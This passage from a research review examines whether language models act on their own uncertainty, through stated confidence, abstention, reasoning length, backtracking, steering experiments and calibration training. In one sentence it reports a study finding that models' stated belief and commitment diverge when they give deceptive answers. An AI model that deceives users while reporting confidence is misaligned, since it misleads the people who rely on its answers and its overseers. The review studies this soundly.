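This is good evidence that something specific to stated confidence can influence the decision. But the pushes were about 12% of the activations' size, twice the largest in the earlier experiment, and a random direction of the same length would be a useful comparison. Kumaran also found that the part of the answer-probability vector not shared with stated confidence changed how often Gemma abstained, so Gemma's decisions can respond to both signals. In Gemma 3, the two vectors were too similar for him to separate their effects.

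### Poor credence or credence mixed with caution

A signal can strongly influence behaviour without containing any information about truth. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) added a sentence to the end of a model's reasoning, saying that the model either did or did not feel confident in its answer. The model could then continue reasoning before it answered or called a tool. Across nine open models and two tasks, the sentence expressing doubt raised tool use by a median of 20.6 percentage points compared with the confident one.

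Only 42% of the resulting changes were in the right direction, meaning towards the tool on questions the model had got wrong without it, or away from the tool on questions the model had got right without it. This was 2 percentage points better than random changes. The sentences were the same for every question, so the model couldn't tell from them which questions it needed help with. But a model with a good estimate of its own chances could have ignored the doubt when its answer was sound.

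In Kumaran's experiment, Gemma 4's results on SimpleQA show most clearly that a signal can predict a model's decisions well but be a poor guide to whether its answers are right. Gemma's stated confidence predicted its decisions much better than answer probability did (0.80 against 0.62), but was barely better than guessing at predicting whether its answers were right. Answer probability was better at that, so the measure we should choose depends on whether we want to explain Gemma's decisions or estimate whether its answers are right. For GPT-4o on the same questions, answer probability was better than the ten-step rating at both.

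Stated confidence may be a credence, but a poor one. On Ramsey's account, a degree of belief must guide action but need not be accurate, and people often act on badly informed opinions. A model might rate an answer highly and commit to it because it contains a familiar name, even though the familiarity doesn't make the answer more likely to be right. Kumaran's analysis would count the influence of familiarity as readiness, although the model might be mistaken about the truth. The analysis can show that part of the signal doesn't track truth, but it can't rule out that this part is an opinion about truth.

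However, a credence should not depend much on how someone asks about it. On SimpleQA, the rank correlation between a model's ten-step and numerical ratings of confidence in its answers was only 0.36 to 0.51, and on MMLU-Pro it was 0.03 for Gemma 3. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* also concludes that stated confidence depends on the format of the question. When a model's credence looks poor, part of the problem may therefore be how it was measured.

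The other reading is that stated confidence mixes a credence with caution. This would be a version of the problem of separating credences from preferences, but here the model's preferences would affect its report as well as its choice. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) distinguish belief, meaning how likely a model thinks a claim is to be true, from commitment, meaning how firmly it would defend the claim. They asked models to report both and found that the two diverged when the models gave deceptive answers. A single confidence rating could combine belief and commitment.

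If the caution depended on the stakes, stated confidence should fall as the penalty for mistakes rises. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* it stayed nearly flat on average. Kumaran measured confidence before the model saw either of two decision prompts, and the prompts still produced very different abstention rates, so at least some caution must enter after the rating. But neither result rules out a fixed reluctance about certain answers, possibly learned in training, that would lower a model's rating whatever the stakes.

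An experimenter could test whether a low confidence rating reflects the model's real credence by letting the model bet against its own answer. Suppose the bet gains 3 points if the answer is wrong and loses 1 if it is right. The expected score is 0.6 at a credence of 60% and −0.8 at 95%. If the ratings reflect real credences, the model should take the bet more often on answers it rates at 60% than on answers it rates at 95%. If a rating is low only because the model is reluctant to commit, the model should refuse the bet, because its credence in the answer is still high.

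## Testing whether reasoning length and backtracking respond to uncertainty

A reasoning model that is uncertain about its answer can recheck its work by writing more text before it replies, without a search tool, an expert or the user. Reasoning models write far more on some questions than on others, and they often interrupt themselves with words such as "wait" and "but", so it is natural to read long reasoning as a sign of uncertainty.

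That reading combines three separate claims: that long reasoning predicts mistakes, that a model reasons for longer because it is unsure, and that it stops because it has become sure. Someone who adds columns of figures by a fixed routine will take longer over a long column and make more mistakes in it. The time spent predicts mistakes even though the person didn't continue because they were unsure or stop because they had become sure.

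### When another check is worth making

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and each check of the work costs $k$ points. Suppose also that a check corrects a wrong answer with probability $s$ and never spoils a right one. For a model with confidence $c$, another check is worthwhile when

$$(1-c)s > k.$$

If the check turns up nothing, the model's confidence should rise to

$$\frac{c}{c + (1-c)(1-s)}.$$

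Suppose each check deducts 0.05 points and catches half of all errors. A model that is 60% sure should check, since it gains 0.2 points on average. If the check finds no error, the model's confidence rises to 75%, and two more checks that find none raise it to 86% and then 92%. A fourth check would gain about 0.04 points, less than the deduction, so the model should stop. A model that starts at 95% should not check.

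The unsure model in this example reaches the same answer four times, so repeating an answer doesn't by itself show that a model is acting out of habit. Low confidence also isn't always a reason to continue. If checks catch only one error in ten, the first check at 60% confidence gains 0.04 points on average and isn't worth making.

### Long reasoning as a warning sign

There is good evidence for the first claim. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) tested six reasoning models on ten sets of questions, counting shorter reasoning as higher confidence. On average, length separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as stated confidence did, with AUROCs within two or three points on a 100-point scale. The two signals were only loosely correlated, and for the larger models their sum was the best measure in 110 of 120 comparisons.

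Length was a poor guide in the Qwen models that these reasoning models came from, so Devic and colleagues concluded that reasoning training changes what length indicates. Althoubi (2026) disputes this in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. On a set of competition mathematics problems, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 in four reasoning models and 0.878 in four models that answered without a separate reasoning stage. The best single result came from Gemma 3 27B, which had no reasoning training.

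Althoubi thinks the type of question explains the disagreement. Length predicted error with an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions, where replies vary less in length. Devic and colleagues mostly used knowledge and multiple-choice questions. If Althoubi is right, length may often predict error because hard problems take more steps, regardless of how confident the model is.

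How well reasoning length signals uncertainty also varies between models. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the same mathematics set peaked at 93.3% for fairly short reasoning and fell to 44.4% for the longest tenth of its replies. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell much less, and was not lowest for the longest tenth. *SELFDOUBT* also calls length inconsistent across models, and proposes measuring whether a model's expressions of doubt are offset by explicit checks. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the median wrong answer came with 1.33 to 4.79 times as much reasoning as the median right one, depending on the benchmark, but the two distributions overlapped substantially, so it is hard to judge a single answer by its length of reasoning.

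Words of doubt might be more informative than length alone, but the evidence is mixed. Althoubi counted words such as "maybe" and "wait" to predict whether Qwen3-8B's answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.807. After he removed what length could predict, this fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. Dividing the count by length instead gave an AUROC of 0.611. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) compared stretches of reasoning of the same length and found that words marking a change of course were more common where the model was more uncertain. Both results can hold, because a word can be more common when a model is uncertain and still be a poor guide to whether its answer is right.

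### Difficulty, doubt and persistence

Hard questions could cause both long reasoning and mistakes. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, tried to control for difficulty by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem. The main task used visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule and fills in a grid. Models tended to reason longer on puzzles that took people longer, though the rank correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30.

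On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models reasoned longer in failed attempts. Some people probably gave up early, since the quickest quarter of their failures involved a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. The models' failed attempts also contained more hedges than successful ones of the same length.

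This fits the idea that models keep working because they are uncertain, but it fits equally well with models writing until they reach an answer. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between different models rather than repeated attempts by one model. The contrast was also less clear on a relational reasoning task, where the direction of the models' pattern depended on how Wang fitted the data. On that task, DeepSeek-V3, which has no separate reasoning stage, also wrote more when it was wrong, so a model can write more on errors without doing anything we would call extended deliberation.

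A cleaner approach is to keep the question the same and change how tempting the wrong answers are. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, did this with Huginn, a small model that reasons by running the same few layers repeatedly instead of writing out its reasoning. They read its probabilities for four options after each of 30 rounds, and counted the search as over once the probabilities had almost stopped changing for three rounds.

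The search took 54% more rounds when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. Unrelated options therefore shortened it by about 35%, although the paper's abstract gives this reduction as 54%. When none of the options was correct, the probabilities stayed spread out through all 30 rounds.

The leading option changed in 32% of the cases with plausible wrong answers. The abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question 72% of the time, and the model ended on the right answer 52% of the time. It did better in these cases than in the rest, which implies that it got fewer than 40% of the rest right.

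This is evidence that the model's probabilities take longer to settle when the choice is harder, but not that the model chose to think for longer, because the researchers ran all 30 rounds every time. Probabilities can settle slowly without the model deciding to keep thinking, just as a pair of scales takes longer to come to rest when the weights are nearly equal.

### The first word of the reasoning

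Sometimes a trivial cue determines how long a model reasons. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) studied small models that DeepSeek had trained on a mix of texts, some with direct solutions and others with much checking and revising. Given the same question, the models tended to check and backtrack at length when the researchers made their reasoning begin with "Okay" or "Alright", but went straight through to an answer when it began with "To".

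By default, the models often chose the wrong reasoning style. On questions such as the capital of France, they tended to reason at length, which lowered their accuracy. On sums in base 7, which a careless solver will calculate in base 10, they tended to work straight through, and making them start with "Okay" improved performance by up to 60%.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that the training examples showed both styles with nothing to indicate why a problem called for one or the other, so the models learned to choose by irrelevant features of the wording. Their study is the best evidence here that reasoning length can come from habit. But a model could also rush a sum in base 7 because it was wrongly confident, and nobody measured its confidence before it began writing. Overconfidence is a much less natural explanation for the long reasoning about capitals.

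### Reasoning after the answer is settled

If models stop reasoning because they have become sure of their answer, they should stop soon after their confidence becomes high. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used three methods to look for the moment when DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B settled on an answer. They trained probes to predict the final answer from the activations so far, cut the reasoning short at various points and made the model answer at once, and had another language model read the reasoning and judge whether it had reached an answer.

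On MMLU, a broad test that mostly requires recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, well before a reader of the text could tell the answer. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave over 90% to one option before the reasoning began, yet DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

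On the harder questions of GPQA Diamond, the probe's accuracy rose gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the gap between how fast the probe and the reader improved. A gap of zero means the text revealed the answer as quickly as the activations did. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions, some of that model's reasoning came after the answer was predictable from its activations.

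A probe that predicts what a model will answer doesn't necessarily measure how sure the model is, because a model can be unsure and still reliably reach the same answer. But cutting the reasoning short reduced accuracy only slightly, which suggests that the later text was mostly unnecessary. On MMLU, stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% kept 97% of its accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA, stopping at 80% also kept 97% of its accuracy and used half the tokens.

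*Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2026) reports similar token savings from using answer probability to decide when to stop reasoning. At each natural break in the reasoning, the method prompts the model for a final answer and records the average probability of the answer's tokens. It ends the run when this probability is high enough, or when it has stayed low or kept dropping for too long. Across several small models, the method used 25% to 50% fewer tokens than full-length reasoning, with similar accuracy.

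Without intervention, the models often kept writing long after answer probability had become high. On competition problems, runs that ended in a right answer averaged about 12,000 tokens, while wrong ones averaged over 25,000. Confidence tended to rise in the wrong runs too, and *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) also found that uncertainty fell similarly in right and wrong runs. A model that stopped as soon as its confidence was high would therefore still stop on many wrong answers.

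These results don't show that the models ignore their confidence. When developers reward only the final answer, training doesn't penalise checking, so $k$ is zero and any remaining doubt is enough to justify another check. The model's behaviour then can't reveal how confident it is. A better test would penalise thinking, for example by telling the model that it loses 0.05 points for every 1,000 tokens. If doubt controls the length of its reasoning, raising the penalty should reduce checking first on answers the model is 95% confident in, and only later on those it is 60% confident in. None of these experiments varied the penalty.

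### Proposing the same answer again

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, tested most directly when models stop reasoning, by looking at what happens each time a model reaches an answer in its reasoning. They ran three 32-billion-parameter models four times on each question, using up to 200 questions from each of five tests. Another language model then marked every *answer proposal*, a sentence that reaches an answer and after which the reasoning could plausibly end.

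Across the three models, about 87% of runs contained only one distinct answer, yet the models averaged about eight proposals per run. Runs in which the models changed their answer had many more proposals, which raised this average. In runs with only one distinct answer, the average was 8.6 for Olmo 3, 6.0 for Qwen 3 and 4.7 for R1 Distill, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning.

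An ideal reasoner might also reach the same answer several times, as in the earlier example, but it should do so more often when it has more reason for doubt. The table gives the average number of proposals in single-answer runs for three of the tests, with each model's overall accuracy in brackets.

| Test | Olmo 3 | Qwen 3 | R1 Distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 8.6 (95.4%) | 7.0 (94.5%) | 6.2 (94.6%) |
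| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 9.7 (80.8%) | 8.7 (71.7%) | 4.7 (63.3%) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 6.7 (61.5%) | 4.1 (67.0%) | 3.2 (60.5%) |

All three models repeated their answers more on school mathematics, which they nearly always got right, than on graduate science. R1 Distill also repeated them more on school mathematics than on competition mathematics. This may be partly because short sums are quick to redo and easy to check. Still, doubt does not easily explain why a model would propose an answer six to nine times when that answer is about 95% likely to be right.

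Cheng and colleagues then measured stated confidence at every proposal by adding the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and averaging the digits, weighted by their probabilities. If becoming confident makes a model stop reasoning, confidence should be higher at the last proposal than at earlier ones. The rank correlation between confidence and stopping was 0.15 over all proposals and 0.22 among proposals within the same run. These correlations are weak, even though perfect agreement would have given only 0.59 and 0.57, because stopping is a yes-or-no outcome and most proposals are not the last. In runs that ended in a wrong answer, the correlations were 0.01 and 0.13.

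Even the within-run figure may overstate the role of confidence. Stated confidence tends to rise as a run goes on, so confidence and stopping would be positively correlated even if a timer ended every run after a fixed number of tokens.

### Steering doubt in the middle of a run

To test whether confidence can cause stopping, Cheng and colleagues built a steering vector from proposals with high and low stated confidence. They took the activations at the end of the added confidence question, but applied the vector at the end of the proposal, without that question in the text. They then measured the probability that the next word would be a word like "Wait", "But" or "Hmm".

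Steering towards doubt raised this probability by 0.36 to 0.42, depending on the model, and steering towards confidence lowered it by 0.22 to 0.34. Steering that merely confused the models would be unlikely to both raise and lower the probability. The vector might have represented how far along the run was rather than confidence, since confident proposals tend to come later. To check this, the researchers chose confident and unconfident proposals from similar positions, which removed 83% of the difference in position but kept 89% of the effect.

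They also let the models continue from a proposal and steered every new token. The table shows how this affected what followed proposals that had not originally been the last.

| Model | Towards confidence: further proposals | Towards confidence: tokens | Towards doubt: further proposals | Towards doubt: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | −6.2 | −1,906 | +6.0 | +3,472 |
| Qwen 3 | −2.0 | −618 | +4.9 | +2,183 |
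| R1 Distill | −4.4 | −1,446 | +3.3 | +1,877 |

Overall accuracy changed by no more than 1.2 percentage points in any of these conditions, so the extra checking helped little. For wrong proposals on questions that the model had answered correctly in some other run, 16% to 17% of the continuations ended in the right answer without steering. Steering towards doubt raised this to 18% to 19%, and steering towards confidence lowered it to 11% to 15%. In the rule for checking, $s$ was therefore small, because more doubt led to more checks but few corrections.

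Doubt may matter more early in a run. When Cheng and colleagues steered Olmo gently towards confidence from the first token, its accuracy on the competition problems fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. When they waited 5,000 tokens before steering, it fell only to 79.2%. With 30 problems, these differences could be due to chance, but they fit the idea that reconsidering helps most with early decisions about how to approach a problem.

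The text itself could also cause the reasoning to end. Where the model had proposed an answer and was about to backtrack, the researchers added a sentence and checked whether the reasoning ended within 128 tokens. A confident sentence made this 16 to 44 percentage points more common. A neutral one, "So the answer is" followed by the answer, made it 6 to 24 points more common. Restating the answer neutrally therefore had between two-fifths and two-thirds of the effect of stating it confidently. Repetition may make the model more confident, or the model may have learned that reasoning usually ends after an answer has appeared several times in a row.

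### Why the transfer works in only one direction

The researchers built a second vector, which they call the commitment direction, from the difference between last proposals and earlier ones. It changed the probability of backtracking about as much as the confidence direction did, but it hardly changed stated confidence. Between the strongest pushes in opposite ways along the vector, stated confidence moved by only 0.6 to 1.2 points on the scale from 0 to 9, compared with 4.3 to 6.1 points for the confidence direction.

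One explanation is that confidence is set before the model chooses the next word, so confidence would influence that choice but not the other way round. The words that each direction promotes support this. In Olmo, the confidence direction favoured words such as "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other. The commitment direction suppressed words such as "However" and "But" and promoted the first token of the marker that ends the reasoning. This would have little effect when the next token has to be a digit.

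Pushing a model towards stopping did not raise its stated confidence, which is some evidence that stated confidence is more than a readiness to commit. But the commitment direction may capture the wording of endings more than a general readiness, so stated confidence could still partly reflect another kind of readiness.

Steering can show that a direction affects a model's behavior, but not whether the model normally relies on it. The researchers therefore also measured, without steering, how far each proposal's activations lay along the confidence direction. This measure had a rank correlation with stopping of 0.49 in Olmo and 0.64 in Qwen, where the maximum possible was 0.87. The correlation stayed positive in runs that ended with a wrong answer (0.36 and 0.58), where stated confidence was almost uninformative. In R1 Distill the correlation was zero, even though steering along the direction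 changed backtracking more in R1 Distill than in either of the other models.

In R1 Distill, backtracking words were less likely where the signal was high (a correlation of −0.46). But after nearly two in five of its earlier proposals, the model kept reasoning without writing a backtracking word. The signal seems to influence whether the model writes "Wait" without determining when it finishes. Cheng and colleagues note that Olmo and Qwen were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, while R1 Distill was trained only by imitation. Perhaps rewards tie stopping to confidence, while imitation teaches the words of doubt without that connection. Three models are too few to tell, and measuring the correlation at several stages of one model's training would be a better test.

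Some runs ended without any sign of confidence. The model remarked on how long it had already spent and said it would go with its current answer. Confidence may therefore be sufficient to end a run but not necessary. Giving up this way is not a failure to use uncertainty, because under the rule for checking, the model should stop when further checks are unlikely to find the error. Wang's human subjects seem to have done the same, but sooner.

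### How much backtracking is doubt

Boppana and colleagues' counts give a rough estimate of how DeepSeek-R1's backtracking relates to its uncertainty. They had a language model mark each step at which the reasoning backtracked, reconsidered something or had a sudden realization. In 215 of 522 runs on MMLU, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% from beginning to end. These runs had 0.020 marked events per step, compared with 0.045 in the other runs.

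According to the paper's abstract, these turns occur almost exclusively in runs with large shifts of belief, but the rates are much closer than that suggests, at 0.045 in those runs and 0.020 in settled ones. If the turns in settled runs come from a habit that operates equally in all runs, that habit accounts for about 44% of the turns in the other runs. Doubt could then explain at most 56%, and some of that may be because harder questions have more places to go wrong. The 56% could also be too low, because a predictable answer doesn't rule out doubt, and some turns in settled runs may have been caused by it.

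The evidence from the timing of reconsiderations is inconclusive. In DeepSeek-R1's runs on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's probabilities as at other times. On GPQA they were not, and in GPT-OSS reconsiderations tended to come before the shifts. The results also changed with the length of the window.

On easy questions, most backtracking probably happens regardless of uncertainty. On harder ones, perhaps half of it is a response to uncertainty, and the steering results make it likely that an internal confidence signal helps cause it, at least in Olmo and Qwen. There is weaker evidence that models stop reasoning because their confidence has become high, since they often continue well after that point and sometimes stop before reaching it.

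## Judging decisions that were trained in or made by an outside rule

Suppose a company wants Model B to stop answering questions it is only 60% sure about. The company could write a program that reads B's confidence and withholds these answers. It could put B's 60% confidence and the penalty for mistakes in the prompt and let B decide whether to answer. Or it could train B to decline such questions. Any of these might give B the same record as Model A, with 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones, but that record wouldn't show whether B now uses its uncertainty.

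### A program that decides for the model

You and colleagues wrote such a program for the eight models that could call Qwen3-32B as a tool. For each of 2,000 trivia questions, they had the model's own answer and Qwen3-32B's answer. The program chose between them by comparing the model's stated confidence, corrected for miscalibration, with the expected score from consulting Qwen3-32B. Averaged over 18 sets of terms, it scored 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the models did when they chose for themselves. Both answers were fixed, so the gain came entirely from better choices between them.

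But the program worked almost as well without the models' confidence. When the researchers replaced each model's confidence with a single number, the model's accuracy on earlier questions, the gains were still 0.185 to 0.276 points.

One reason is that the payoffs alone often determined the better choice. The larger model's stated accuracy was 64%, so the program consulted it when confidence was below 0.64 minus the cost of waiting. At a cost of 0.8 or 1.5 points, that cut-off is below zero, so the program never consulted it. In some sets of terms the cost fell on the model's own answers instead, which raised the cut-off, sometimes above 1. As a result, the better action was the same at any confidence in 7 of the 18 sets. The program gained 0.271 points, nearly the largest improvement, for Gemma-4-E4B-it, whose confidence never varied. The gains show how badly the models had chosen, but not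 that their confidence on individual questions was informative.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, found a case where a better estimate for each question did help. Under their scoring rule, a right answer scores $1-\tau$, a wrong one scores $-\tau$ and declining scores 0, so answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above $\tau$. Their program released an answer from Qwen3-14B only if the answer's estimated chance of being right exceeded $\tau$. One estimate came from the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct. The other came from a *selector*, a version of the same model that they trained on 8,000 graded answers to judge whether an answer was right.

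Averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, the selector released 30.9% of the answers to trivia questions, compared with 20.2% for the original estimate. The share of released answers that were wrong fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. Using the same 8,000 grades to recalibrate the original estimate did not improve the results, so the selector must have learned information the estimate didn't contain. On a second set of questions, though, both versions of the program scored worse than they would have by declining every question.

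In these arrangements the answering model doesn't use its uncertainty, because it would behave the same way if someone deleted the program. The same is true of RiskEval's calculation of what models would have scored by following their stated confidence.

One could reply that the model and the program together form an agent. As with the simulated characters whose planning step used their stored goals, a system that withholds answers at low confidence acts on its confidence, even if the language model inside it does not. But the confidence would have a very narrow role, because it would not affect searching or hedging unless someone wrote rules for those too.

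### Putting the number back into the prompt

For example, You and colleagues added score tables to three models' prompts. Each table stated the model's calibrated confidence and its expected score from consulting the expert, and the model still made the decision. The tables made the models' own answers less accurate. Expected scores changed by between −0.265 and +0.026 points per question, and when the researchers changed the wording and the terms, all three models did worse with the table than without it. When a rule outside the model made the same comparison, all three scores improved.

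The models may have done badly because they had to read the table, compare the scores and answer a science question in a single token. Wu, Tam and colleagues had more success with prompt chaining, which uses a separate call for each step. *I-CALM* uses a similar arrangement that asks the model for its confidence, states the payoffs and lets the model choose whether to answer.

Even a success would be hard to interpret. If B declines after reading that its confidence is 60%, it may only be following a number in its prompt, as it would if the number described some other model. An experimenter could test this by swapping the numbers, writing 60% beside a question where B's measured confidence was 95%, and the reverse. If B's decisions followed the written numbers completely, they would provide no evidence that B uses any other uncertainty, but they wouldn't show that it doesn't. A person who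 trusts their own notes might also follow a note that someone had altered.

### Training the decision

You et al. fine-tuned three small models on 800 questions under many combinations of expert accuracy and cost. They set the targets using each model's confidence before training, so that consulting the expert was right whenever the expected score from consulting was higher than that confidence. If training can connect a model's decisions to its confidence, this method should do so.

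On new questions, regret fell by 59% to 87%, from 0.100–0.129 points per question to 0.016–0.041. But the models became less consistent. An expert who is right 80% of the time, with a 0.2-point deduction for asking, is worth the same as one who is right 95% of the time with a 0.35-point deduction, so a model should make the same choice in both cases. In tests with groups of three such equivalent offers, the share of groups in which a model's choices differed rose from 0.05–0.10 to 0.11–0.31. This increase is less damaging than it sounds, because a model that ignores the terms altogether is perfectly consistent.

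The control experiments raise more doubt about what the models learned. In one, the researchers shifted the terms shown to Qwen3-4B from one training example to another but kept the original targets. The model could no longer learn how accuracy and cost should affect its choice, yet its regret still fell by 56%, compared with 80% when the main method used the correct terms. In another, which kept the waiting cost at 0.2 points, regret fell by 51%. Well over half of the improvement therefore didn't require learning to weigh all the terms. The control models may have learned to consult below a fixed confidence level, or just to consult less often.

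Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning to choose between answering and declining. Before training, when the prompt stated a threshold, the model answered 79.4% of the trivia questions and got 42.9% of those answers wrong. After training with rewards that depended on the threshold, it answered 27.6% of the questions and got 22.1% of those answers wrong. Declining at random would have left the error rate about the same, so the model had probably become selective about which questions it answered.

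The model whose reward depended on the threshold in the prompt had not learned much about stakes. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions it answered by only 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points for a control version whose reward ignored the threshold. The program that used the selector cut the share of answers it released from about 41% to 21%, because it applied the threshold directly.

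The training method may explain part of this. It compares the reward for each sampled reply with the average reward for other replies to the same question. A right answer always scores exactly 1 point more than a wrong one:

$$(1-\tau) - (-\tau) = 1.$$

If all the sampled replies are answers, the threshold $\tau$ cancels out of the comparison, so the model can learn about it only from groups of replies that include an abstention. The threshold-dependent reward also helped in some of the three repeats of the training and hurt in others, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning can't do better.

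### Training the report

Other researchers train what a model says about its confidence, and leave its decisions alone. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence $q$, and rewarded it with

$$R = y - (q - y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is

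$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2.$$

The average score is highest when the model's reported confidence $q$ equals the answer's chance of being right $p$, and it is then $p^2$. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if the model reports 60%, and about 0.24 if it reports 95%. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The reward improved calibration. On questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with it had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training that rewarded only right answers. Accuracy was about the same. On other kinds of questions, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.46.

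But Model B could earn the highest possible reward here without changing how it behaves, because the reward depends only on its answer and stated confidence. Damani and colleagues did use the stated confidence. They sampled several answers, and a program, not the model, weighted each answer's vote by its confidence. This was more accurate than an ordinary majority vote.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to express uncertainty in words instead of numbers. They sampled ten answers to each question, measured how much the others agreed with each one, and added a matching phrase, such as "possible" for 40% to 55% and "very likely" for 80% to 90%. They then fine-tuned the model on its own hedged answers. For OLMo2 13B, this raised the faithfulness score described earlier from 0.52 to 0.78, and the score was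 almost as high on two other collections of questions.

A model that always says "maybe" can score 0.75, but this one used the whole range of hedges, so uniform hedging can't explain its score. Its hedges also differed between answers to the same question, and the question's appearance can't explain that difference. When asked who directed *Anything Else*, it called Woody Allen "very likely" in several samples and another answer "almost impossible".

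On one set of questions, the trained model described its own answer as impossible or almost impossible 54% of the time, but gave the answer anyway. For instance, it said it was almost impossible that Roger Michell had directed *Two of Us*. Someone who believed that would normally say they didn't know. The researchers wanted to leave the model's answers unchanged and didn't train it to decline, so this isn't a failure of their method. But good hedging after such training is no evidence that the model would decline, search or ask.

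### Telling use from habit

On a dispositional account, a connection between confidence and action counts even if it came from training. Ramsey's chicken also had to learn to avoid the caterpillars. But training may have only taught the model a routine that suits the training conditions, without connecting its decisions to its confidence. After training, experimenters can check for this by changing the payoffs, the wording or the behaviour being tested.

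New payoffs are informative only where the suspected habit would lead to the wrong decision. When You and colleagues tested waiting penalties of 0.4 to 0.7 points, mostly higher than those in training, regret fell by 0.217 and 0.187 points in the two Qwen3-4B control models. The main training methods reduced it by 0.067 to 0.198 points in Qwen3-4B and Gemma. The controls did well because a model that seldom consults has low regret when the penalty for consulting is high. When the researchers moved the penalty to the model's own answers, which made consulting more attractive, regret in the control models rose by 0.152 and 0.096 points.

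SmolLM3-3B showed the opposite pattern after training with the correct terms. Its regret fell by 0.177 to 0.205 points when its own answers carried the cost, and rose by 0.031 to 0.095 at high waiting costs. A model that had only learned to consult more often would give the same results, and either test alone could have made a habit look like good judgement.

Regret also fell, by 0.059 to 0.103 points, when You and colleagues described the cost as a wait. This is a weaker test, because a general habit of consulting more or less often could easily persist when only the wording changes.

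The most demanding test is to train one behaviour and measure another. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) did this with two kinds of report in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They trained some copies of GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state their confidence in an answer as a number, and others to say which of two questions they were more likely to get right. They based the training targets for both tasks on how often the model's sampled answers agreed.

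Each kind of training improved the task it targeted, and the improvement partly carried over to new subjects such as medicine, but not reliably to the other task. In GPT-4.1-mini, training on confidence numbers slightly worsened its choices between questions, and training on choices did not improve its confidence numbers. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned two separate routines instead of two ways to express one uncertainty signal. The difference in timing between the tasks may also have mattered, since the model had to choose between the questions before answering either.

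Training on both tasks together gave GPT-4.1-mini better numbers on new subjects than training on numbers alone, and often better choices too. Joint training also improved Llama's numbers, but its choices were worse than after training on choices alone. Even success on both tasks would be weak evidence of a shared signal, because the model had practised both. An experimenter would need to leave another behaviour out of training and then test it without training the model further.

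The experimenter could train Model B to decline at low confidence, then give it a search tool or offer it bets against its own answers. If B began to search more at 60% confidence than at 95%, and to bet accordingly, training would have led it to use its confidence in decisions other than declining. If it only declined more, it would have learned a routine specific to declining. None of these training studies included such a test.

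### Whether a recalibrated number is the model's own

A result from Kumaran and colleagues complicates the view that a corrected confidence score can never be the model's own, since a researcher calculates it afterwards. In a further set of regressions, they compared how well raw and temperature-scaled answer probability predicted whether models would decline under the careful prompt. The table shows pseudo-R² for regressions with only the controls for difficulty, retrievability and wording, and for regressions that also included one of the confidence measures.

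| Model | Controls only | With raw confidence | With recalibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.153 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.143 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.034 | 0.043 | 0.191 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.121 |

For GPT-4o, the recalibrated number added almost six times as much as the raw one. The researchers chose the scaling constant without looking at when the model declined. They suggest that the recalibrated number better reflects the model's hidden confidence.

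The explanation may be more mundane. Raw probabilities tend to bunch near 100%, where a logistic curve in raw probability can't easily separate them. Temperature scaling spreads them out.

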